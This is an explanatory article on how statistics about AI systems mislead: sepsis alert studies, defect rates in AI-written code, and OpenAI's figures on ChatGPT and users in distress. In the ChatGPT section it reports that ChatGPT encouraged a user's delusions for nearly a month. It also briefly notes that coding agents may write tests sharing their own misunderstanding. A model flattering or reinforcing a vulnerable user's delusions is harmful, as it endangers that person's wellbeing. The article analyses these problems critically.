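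University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a test of a different sepsis warning system, from the records company Epic, on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The system seemed accurate partly because its later predictions drew on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered once they suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that its success rate in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87 to 53 percent when the researchers used only predictions made before a blood culture order.

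We can also ask how many deaths we should expect faster treatment to prevent. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* found that each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 7 percent higher odds of death in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. For sepsis without shock, the estimate was 3 percent, which could be due to chance. The estimates varied considerably with which other factors the researchers adjusted for.

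Suppose a prompt response to the alert brings antibiotics forward by two hours. If every patient had septic shock, a death rate of 17.6 percent would fall to about 15.7 percent, a relative reduction of 11 percent. If none had shock, the relative reduction would be about 5 percent. The study's estimated reductions of 15 to 19 percent are larger than both figures, though the confidence intervals for both estimates include 11 percent but not 5 percent. A prompt response may also bring fluids and closer monitoring, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the two groups differed from the start.

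### Surviving long enough to get a response

Defining exposure by what the clinician does after the alert also creates what epidemiologists call immortal time bias. Patients have to survive until the clinician responds to be counted in the "responded" group, so none of them can have died during the period before the response, which is the "immortal" time.

Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 100 of them die on the first day, before anyone responds. On the second day, doctors respond to the alerts for half of the 900 survivors. The response has no effect, and 10 percent of each half die later.

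The "responded" group then has 45 deaths among 450 patients, or 10 percent. The other group has 45 later deaths plus the 100 early ones among 550 patients, or 26 percent. The response seems to cut the death rate by 62 percent even though it has no effect. The analyst can remove the error by including only patients who were alive at the start of the second day, which gives 10 percent in both groups.

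The TREWS study limits this bias by measuring time from the alert for every patient and by allowing only three hours for a response. A patient who dies two hours after the alert, before anyone confirms it, is still counted as a death in the slow group, but few patients die that soon.

At the adjusted rates, about 469 patients in the slow group died. The result would disappear only if about 64 of them, or 14 percent, died within three hours and a clinician would otherwise have confirmed their alerts in time. If deaths were spread evenly over a six-day stay, only about 2 percent would fall in the first three hours. Immortal time bias may therefore have inflated the reduction slightly, but it is very unlikely to have produced it.

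The choice of patients probably shrinks this bias further. According to Nemati and colleagues, the study included only patients who got their first antibiotics within 24 hours after the alert, so anyone who died before getting antibiotics was in neither group.

But that rule can create its own bias. Suppose a patient has a mild infection that would clear up without treatment. If the doctor confirms the alert and starts antibiotics, the patient can enter the study as a survivor in the prompt group. If the doctor dismisses the alert and gives no antibiotics, the patient still survives but does not appear in the study.

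### When the alert changes who has sepsis

An alert can also change how many patients doctors diagnose with sepsis. In the next example, 10,000 patients with infections come to a hospital each year, and 345 of them die. These numbers are the same before and after the hospital installs an alert. The alert leads doctors to diagnose sepsis in 500 patients with milder illness, 25 of whom die.

| Patients | Before: deaths / patients | Rate | After: deaths / patients | Rate |
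| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosed with sepsis | 200 / 1,000 | 20% | 225 / 1,500 | 15% |
| Other infections | 145 / 9,000 | 1.6% | 120 / 8,500 | 1.4% |
| All | 345 / 10,000 | 3.45% | 345 / 10,000 | 3.45% |

Deaths per sepsis case fall by a quarter, although the same number of people die. The death rate among the other patients also falls, because the 500 were sicker than the average patient in that group. Here the AI changes the denominator, whereas the risk with AI Consult was that it changed the notes physicians used to count errors.

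Something similar can happen without AI. Biesack reports that sepsis hospitalisations in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade, and asks whether the rise reflects sicker patients or changes in documentation.

Standard criteria applied to the records afterwards are safer than doctors' diagnoses, but they usually rely on evidence that a doctor suspected infection, such as orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt these orders. The simplest protection is to count deaths among everyone admitted. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study that used this outcome. An AI automatically called an emergency team to patients who were getting worse, and deaths among inpatients were lower with the AI. A study that counts all deaths still needs a fair comparison group.

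### Comparing hospitals and wards with and without alerts

The direct way to find out whether TREWS saves lives is to compare similar patients with and without it. Patients without TREWS may still be covered by some kind of alert. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a simpler pop-up that used fixed rules at one hospital.

A before-and-after study, the design NHTSA used for Autosteer, includes patients with both fast and slow responses in each period, so researchers don't have to sort patients by what clinicians did. Nemati's group at UCSD studied its own system this way. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths among emergency patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share who received all recommended treatments rose by 5 points. But the study measured deaths per sepsis case, and hospitals that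 install an alert often retrain staff at the same time.

Death rates may also have been falling already. A hospital can check by looking at death rates over the same period in wards that did not get the system. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a warning system went live. When the researchers subtracted the change in comparison units, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the system had no effect.

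In a staggered rollout, a hospital switches the alert on in different wards at different times. Suppose the death rate falls from 4 to 3 percent on every ward over a year for reasons unrelated to the alert. A before-and-after study could lead readers to attribute this 25 percent reduction to the alert. Comparing wards with and without the alert in the same month would show no difference.

If wards or clinics get the alert in random order, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial, a type of cluster-randomized trial. Cluster randomization assigns whole wards or clinics instead of individual patients, which makes sense for an alert that everyone on a ward sees. In a stepped-wedge trial, alert periods tend to come later than control periods, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for other changes over time.

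The largest such trial of sepsis alerts is SCREEN, which ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. According to Critical Care Reviews, the software ran silently on control wards, which is also how Penda's shadow mode worked. The researchers planned for 65,250 patients and recorded about 60,000. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15 percent lower with the alert (interval 7 to 23 percent).

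That is close to the revised TREWS figure, but SCREEN counted deaths among all ward patients, most of whom did not have sepsis. New diagnoses therefore could not lower its death rate. SCREEN is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it tested a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so it does not show that machine learning adds anything.

Randomized trials of machine-learning alerts have been much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another 2026 review, describes two:

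- One trial at a single centre included 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 with standard care.
- A cluster-randomized trial in Thailand included 574 patients with sepsis. The share who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

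Detecting a fall in deaths from 17.6 to 15 percent would take about 6,300 patients with sepsis, and more if researchers assigned whole wards rather than individual patients. Both trials had about a tenth of that number. Their main results concern the speed of treatment, a surrogate outcome, and four minutes is too little to visibly affect deaths at the rates above. The review of study designs also found mixed results. One randomized study by Shimabukuro and colleagues reported fewer deaths with machine-learning monitoring, while another by Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

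### Clearance without data on deaths

The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software in April 2026. FDA (2026), the summary of the evidence, covers how accurately the software flags sepsis and includes no data on deaths. In 7,732 hospital visits, the software flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis (79.4 percent) close enough to onset to count as detected. It raised no flag in 89.5 percent of the visits without sepsis.

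The test plan required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent on both measures. For patients with sepsis it was 74.2 percent, so the software missed that target, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, about one in nine. Clinicians therefore have to decide which flags to act on, and the 2022 study's exposure depended on that decision.

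In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the software. Devices often reach this stage without evidence on deaths. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

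## Defects in AI-written code when authorship is uncertain

Many software projects have no reliable record of which code an AI wrote. Companies still publish figures on AI and defects, some unfavorable to AI and others favorable. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, reported in *Our new report* (2025) that code changes written with AI had 1.7 times as many problems as changes written by people alone. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has said that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

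Both claims could be true, since an AI might write worse code than people and still be good at finding bugs. Both also give customers a reason to buy AI code review. Anthropic's figure comes from rerunning the reviewer on old changes, so it holds only if engineers would have acted on the warnings, and it does not show how many false alarms they would have had to read.

### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

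A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other developers can review before accepting. CodeRabbit examined 470 of them from open-source projects, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second, a ratio of 1.68.

CodeRabbit acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote the code and assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were human. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports explicit traces of an AI agent in 5 percent of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in another collection. If 5 percent of CodeRabbit's human group were also AI-written, and had as many issues on average as those labelled as AI, the true ratio of issues per AI pull request to issues per human one would be 1.74. At 30 percent, it would be 2.37.

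But the unlabelled AI code may be better than the labelled code, because developers who rework an agent's code may submit it under their own names, while those who leave it unchanged may keep the label. This invented example shows how much that could matter.

| Pull requests | Number | Issues per pull request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, labelled | 200 | 10.83 |
| AI, unlabelled | 300 | 5.00 |
| Human | 500 | 7.32 |

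The 800 pull requests without a label average 6.45 issues, so a comparison by label reproduces CodeRabbit's result. But the 500 AI pull requests average 7.33 issues, the same as the human ones, so the difference comes entirely from which developers left the label on.

CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request, not per line. If the AI pull requests were more than 1.68 times as long as the others, they had fewer issues per line. A length difference that large is plausible, because Horikawa and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of changes) labelled as Claude Code's changed a median of 60 lines, compared with 21 for human commits from the same period.

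The largest gap, more than threefold, was in readability, which includes naming and local conventions. Logic and correctness problems, which are more worrying for the software's users, were 75 percent more common in the AI group.

### Five ways to record AI use

| Record | What counts as AI use | What it misses or miscounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Everything written by a developer with access | Developers who never use the tool, and people without a licence who paste code from a chatbot |
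| Accepted suggestion | Code a developer takes from the assistant in their editor | Pasted code, and suggestions the developer later edits or deletes |
| Commit label | Changes that name an AI tool or come from its account | Changes with the label removed, and human edits inside labelled changes |
| Self-report | Use that developers remember and admit | Forgotten or embarrassing use, and usually which changes it affected |
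| Detector | Code that resembles AI output | Short or edited AI passages, and human code in a similar style |

None of the five reliably captures AI review of human code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, so even a line an engineer typed by hand may have changed because of AI.

Researchers often use commit labels that credit AI because anyone can read them in public projects. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats these labels as a lower bound on AI use, since a developer can accept suggestions or have an AI write code locally and then commit it as usual. Horikawa and colleagues note that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can replace its label with any text. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for crediting the assistant Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. An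 analyst counting labels could mistake a new default for a change in AI use.

A study's method of finding AI-written code could also affect the defect rate it measures. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several search methods. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many studies do, would have found 3.3 percent of them. The paper also found that agents visible in pull requests mostly appear to build features, while agents visible in commits mostly appear to do maintenance. New features may well contain more bugs than routine maintenance, so a study of pull requests could find a higher defect rate for AI than a study of commits.

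Code comments have a similar problem. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched public files for comments crediting an AI tool and found 82,413 candidates, of which 92 percent credited ChatGPT and 7 percent Copilot. These shares may reflect crediting habits more than actual use. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer may note where it came from, but few people would annotate an autocompleted line.

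Even the people involved sometimes disagree about whether AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines and had no AI label. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector can cover unlabelled code, and if we know its error rates, we can correct the share it reports:

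true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the first section's correction for visit logs, written with shares instead of counts. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used it in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) to estimate that AI wrote about 30 percent of US contributors' Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub by the end of 2024.

A detector's sensitivity depends on how people use the AI. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares how probable a file's text is under two versions of a language model, one trained on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written files, a specificity of 99 percent. Its sensitivity was 79.4 percent for files that an AI wrote from a description, but only 5.7 percent for human-written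 files in which an AI filled gaps.

Suppose the detector flags 5 percent of a company's files. If AI wrote whole files from descriptions, the true share of AI-written files is (0.05 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.794 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.784, or 5.1 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other uses of AI.

| How the AI was used | Sensitivity | True share of files with AI code |
| --- | --- | --- |
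| Wrote the file from a description | 79.4% | 5% |
| Refactored (reorganised) existing code | 31.3% | 13% |
| Completed a file that a person began | 12.0% | 36% |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 5.7% | 85% |

So the same 5 percent could mean that AI touched a twentieth of the files or most of them. A real company would use AI in a mix of ways, and the analyst would need to know that mix to choose the right sensitivity.

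Specificity is easier to check, because plenty of code predates AI assistants. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 0.6 percent of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022. There is no comparable archive of real AI-assisted code with known authorship, so researchers usually generate their own examples. Daniotti and colleagues had one model describe human-written functions and another write new functions from those descriptions, which resembles the easiest case in the table. If real AI code was harder to detect than these examples, their 30 percent estimate is too low. They reduced this problem by analysing only functions in which more than 80 percent of the lines had changed.

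### When the share is right but the defect comparison is wrong

Comparing defects requires knowing which changes an AI wrote, and a correct overall share does not identify them. In Horikawa and colleagues' tests, the best detector found about half of the labelled AI commits and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the others, though some of those may have been AI commits without labels. It relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes, and large changes have more room for bugs.

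Suppose AI wrote half of 10,000 changes and people wrote the other half, and 10 percent of each half contain a defect. The detector has roughly those overall error rates, but it flags defective changes more often because they tend to be larger.

| Changes | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, defective | 500 | 70% | 350 |
| AI, clean | 4,500 | 47.8% | 2,150 |
| Human, defective | 500 | 15% | 75 |
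| Human, clean | 4,500 | 5% | 225 |

The detector flags 2,800 changes, or 28 percent. With a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, the formula gives (0.28 − 0.06) ÷ 0.44 = 50 percent, which is the correct share of AI-written changes. But 15.2 percent of the flagged changes are defective, against 8.0 percent of the rest, so AI appears to nearly double the defect rate even though it has no effect.

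As with the visit logs, using the same error rates to correct defective and clean changes makes this worse, raising the ratio from 1.9 to 4.9. The analyst would need separate error rates for each.

Comparing only changes of similar size would remove much of the bias, but also most of the information the detector uses. One of the detectors tested by Horikawa and colleagues ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one 79 percent of the time, and another did so 86 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Among commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, these rates fell to 54 and 60 percent.

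A placebo test can reveal the bias. Daniotti and colleagues applied their detector to code from before AI assistants were common, so everything it flagged was a false alarm, and found no significant link between flagged code and developers' output. Someone studying defects could similarly check whether flagged code from 2019 has more bugs than unflagged code. If it does, the detector is picking out buggy code whether or not an AI wrote it.

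Some detectors may be too weak for any correction. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used a detector called DetectCodeGPT to examine whether AI-generated code is associated with bugs. It found that the share of code flagged as AI in active projects declined between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to believe given how quickly developers adopted AI in those years. When Xu and colleagues tested DetectCodeGPT on files from newer models, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of human files, it flagged only 0.4 percent of files with AI code. These rates make the correction formula's denominator negative, so the result is meaningless. On another benchmark, the detector found 6.5 percent of AI files at the same false-alarm rate, which is still very few.

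### Fewer defects per line, more defects in total

AI also changes how much code people produce, so the choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, a team of ten developers starts using an AI agent.

| Per month | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 60,000 | +200% |
| Code changes | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| Releases | 4 | 6 | +50% |
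| Defects that reach users | 40 | 72 | +80% |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.2 | −40% |
| Defects per change | 0.20 | 0.18 | −10% |
| Defects per release | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Defects per developer | 4.0 | 7.2 | +80% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 40 percent fewer defects per line while users of its software encounter 80 percent more defects. Those users may also get more features, so the total number of defects doesn't fully measure whether they are better off.

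CodeRabbit cites real figures that show a similar pattern. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* attributes them to a report by Cortex. In one year, pull requests per author rose 20 percent and incidents per pull request rose 23.5 percent, so incidents per author rose about 48 percent. These figures compare two years rather than AI-written code with human-written code, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the increases.

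At Anthropic the amount of code has grown much faster. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports from the company's securities filing that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Defects per line would have to fall by about 98 percent to keep defects per engineer from rising. If Claude's review really prevented a third of the bugs that cause incidents, a 50 percent increase in the number of changes would cancel the benefit.

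Lines are also a poor denominator because an AI may use more of them for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had to assume equal quality and verbosity per line to estimate what an earlier, eightfold increase in Anthropic's code meant for productivity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, research staff in an internal poll typically estimated that their output had risen about fourfold. If both figures applied to the same people, each unit of useful work would take twice as many lines as before. Defects per line could then halve without any piece of work becoming more reliable.

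AI can lower the average number of defects per change without making risky changes any safer, because people use it for many small, safe fixes that would otherwise not have been worth doing. Anthropic found that 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks were minor fixes of this kind.

### Which defects count

Review comments are plentiful, but their number depends on how closely reviewers read the code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If reviewers read less of each change, they will find fewer defects per line even if the code has not improved.

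Failed tests are a weak measure of defects in agent-written code because agents can run the tests and fix the failures before submitting. Fixing those failures is useful, but it leaves the bugs that the tests don't cover, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

Automated scans for vulnerabilities and other flaws apply the same rules to every file. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses them in 6,699 projects to check which issues each labelled AI commit introduced or fixed. This avoids attributing existing flaws to AI, but it covers only AI use that left a label. Scans also cannot show whether a flaw will ever harm anyone.

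Production incidents, such as outages, are the defect measure closest to the harm that matters, but they are rarer than the others and may occur months after the change that introduced the bug. A study that follows new AI code for a few weeks and old human code for years will find more incidents from the human code. A fair comparison counts incidents over the same length of time after each change.

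### When almost nobody writes code by hand

In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The figure was above 80 percent in May, and in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. (An earlier post, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, gave 70 to 90 percent, but for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which is a looser definition.)

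The code that humans still write is unlikely to be typical. Engineers might keep the most delicate work for themselves, which would make AI look safer than it is. For example, if routine code has one defect per thousand lines and delicate code has five, whoever writes it, AI-written code would have a lower defect rate only because more of it is routine.

| Code | AI: defects / thousand lines | Human: defects / thousand lines |
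| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 87 / 87 | 3 / 3 |
| Delicate | 15 / 3 | 35 / 7 |
| All | 102 / 90 (1.1 per thousand) | 38 / 10 (3.8 per thousand) |

AI code appears to have 70 percent fewer defects only because AI and engineers do different work. If engineers instead wrote by hand only the changes too trivial to delegate, AI would look worse than it is.

As with simple and complex clinic visits, comparing AI-written code with similar human-written code removes the distortion, but only if each group of similar code contains both. Epidemiologists call this condition positivity. If people no longer write any routine code by hand, no statistical adjustment can show how many defects they would introduce in it today.

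Detection errors also become more serious as the share of human-written files shrinks. Suppose a detector catches 79.4 percent of AI-written files, as Xu and colleagues' did for files written from a description, and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written files. If 900 of 1,000 files are AI-written, the detector would leave 284 unflagged, and about 185 of those (65 percent) would be AI-written.

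The company could use its code from before 2025 as a benchmark, but more than its use of AI has changed since then. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, so the engineers directing Claude may be more experienced than those who wrote the older code. Commits without an AI label have also grown in the open-source projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, from a median of 16 lines in 2020–21 to 21 in 2025–26, though some of the recent ones probably contain AI code.

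### Randomized evidence on code quality

Random assignment avoids the authorship problem because the analyst can compare the groups as assigned without knowing who wrote each line. But the trials that Daniotti and colleagues cite mostly measured speed and output, not defects.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomized trial that examined code quality. Some developers wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and others later extended it without one. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently the second group extended the two kinds of code. When the original author was a habitual AI user, code written with AI scored 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth, an automated measure of maintainability, after the second developer had changed it. That is half a standard deviation, though the original author's skill in the programming language mattered more.

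This is some evidence that AI assistance doesn't necessarily make code harder for the next developer to maintain. But the trial measured maintainability, which is a proxy for defects, and it predates widespread use of agents that complete whole tasks alone.

A trial of production incidents would be larger but feasible for a big software company. The company would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare later incidents in the two groups. Detecting a drop in the share of changes that cause an incident from 2 percent to 1.5 percent would take about 22,000 changes, or more if changes by the same developer tend to have similar results.

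A company where AI writes 90 percent of the code may be unwilling to stop using AI for half of its tasks. It could still randomize how it uses AI, for instance by having a person read every line of some changes and only an AI reviewer read the others. The result would show whether the company can safely do without the human reviewer, though not whether AI-written code has fewer defects than human code.

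## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT and users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in mental health conversations. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These figures don't measure what happened to the users, and to produce them OpenAI has to find rare conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones.

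### Where the 65 to 80 percent comes from

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on guides, which it calls taxonomies, for how ChatGPT should respond to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the 65 to 80 percent figure refers to answers that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies". The company updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3 and published three kinds of evidence.

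| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates from live traffic | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% fewer bad answers | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Automated scores on hard test conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Compliance up from 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings on hard conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 39% fewer bad answers | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |

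Only the first row supports the headline claim, and OpenAI reports the reductions without giving the rates of bad answers before or after the update. A 65 percent reduction could mean that bad answers in these conversations fell from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If 1.2 million people each get one relevant answer a week, that is 78,000 fewer bad answers a week in the first case and 7,800 in the second.

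TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported the claimed drop in bad responses as a rise in good ones, saying that the new version gives desirable responses about 65 percent more often. If bad responses fell by 65 percent, from 10 to 3.5 percent of the total, good ones would rise from 90 to 96.5 percent, an increase of only about 7 percent.

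The test scores imply even larger reductions in two of the three areas. Failures fell by 89 percent for psychosis or mania and 94 percent for emotional reliance, but by 61 percent for suicide and self-harm. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests were built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well. That makes almost any newer model look better. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10 percent of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 percent and the new one about 90 percent.

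OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model passed 27 percent of one new test and half of the other. But on two self-harm tests that already existed, failures fell by only 44 and 47 percent. The update may really have helped more in the areas with new tests, because OpenAI was targeting them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI reveals little about these tests beyond the category names, as the programmer Simon Willison complained (Willison, 2025).

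### How far the clinicians agreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated about 1,800 answers independently of OpenAI's automated graders. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their ratings cannot confirm a 65 percent reduction since August.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of answers. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who each approve half of the answers at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

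kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports 83.3 percent agreement between experts and an automated judge, which is a kappa of 0.667. OpenAI does not report how many answers its clinicians approved. If they approved half, their kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80 percent, chance agreement was 68 percent and their kappa was between 0.09 and 0.28.

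Disagreement of this size could make a real improvement look much smaller than it is. Suppose bad answers fall from 40 to 14 percent, a 65 percent reduction, and each clinician independently misjudges 15 percent of answers. Two clinicians would then agree about 75 percent of the time, and they would rate 43 percent of the old answers and 25 percent of the new ones as bad. The measured reduction would be 42 percent, close to what OpenAI's clinicians found. This assumes that each answer has a correct rating, which is doubtful if experts disagree about what ChatGPT should say.

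### Which model answered, and for how long

ChatGPT can change models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing this. He said the system chooses a model for each message and the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

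OpenAI introduced routing and the new model within weeks of each other. It credits the 65 percent reduction for psychosis and mania to the GPT-5 update, but for suicide and self-harm it mentions both "additional safeguards and the improved model."

Routing alone could produce a reduction of that size. If the default model gives bad answers 10 percent of the time and the reasoning model 2 percent, sending 80 percent of sensitive messages to the reasoning model lowers the overall rate to 3.6 percent. Bad answers fall by 64 percent even though neither model has changed. ChatGPT users benefit either way, but a company that builds its own chatbot on the new model may not get the router.

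Conversation length also matters. Suppose each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being bad. A conversation with 100 answers then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad answer. Cutting the rate per answer by 65 percent lowers that chance to 30 percent, so the number of conversations with a bad answer falls by only 53 percent.

Bad answers are more common in long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described difficulty keeping their models safe as conversations go on. OpenAI reports that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a test of hard, long conversations, but it does not break down the reduction in bad answers it reports for live traffic by conversation length.

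In one extreme case, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Brooks would count once in a weekly share of users, but his conversations could add hundreds of bad answers to a count of responses.

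### Users, messages and people

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The percentage of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

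The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two figures into numbers of people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs* adds all three categories to get nearly 3 million people. But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the total could be from 1.2 million, if the categories overlap completely, to just under 3 million.

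A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.15 percent if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8 percent if they were different people each week.

The 65 percent reduction uses a third denominator, answers in sensitive conversations. This is a better choice than all messages, because a rate based on all messages would fall whenever people used ChatGPT more for homework. But it still doesn't give the total number of bad answers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If sensitive conversations grew by 25 percent along with users, a 65 percent lower rate would mean 56 percent fewer bad answers in total.

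### Finding one user in 700

Suppose 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. Among a million users, 1,500 are real cases, and the detector finds 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500, so about 57 percent of the users it flags are real cases.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Share that are real |
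| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 | 57% |
| 99.95% | 1,350 | 499 | 1,849 | 73% |

If engineers raise the specificity to 99.95 percent, the number of flagged users falls by 21 percent. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the number of people at risk had fallen by a fifth, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. But it does not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it corrected for them. If 0.15 percent is the share flagged by the first detector in the table, the correction used for AI-written code gives a true share of about 0.056 percent, or 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the detector instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the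 real cases, the true number is 2.4 million.

False alarms can also distort the rate of bad answers. Suppose each flagged user gets one answer, 20 percent of the answers to real cases are bad, and all the answers to false alarms are fine. The first detector then gives a rate of 270 in 2,349, or 11.5 percent, and the more accurate one gives 14.6 percent. The measured rate would rise by about a quarter only because the detector had improved. This distortion would largely cancel out if OpenAI used the same detector for August and October, though it warns that its tools change and that future measurements may not be comparable.

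A detector that hasn't changed might still flag different people after the model is updated. If the new model asks distressed users whether they are thinking about suicide, more of them may say explicitly that they are. The recorded share of users at risk would then rise because the model did something useful, much as a sepsis alert can raise the number of diagnoses.

### Tests by outsiders and later updates

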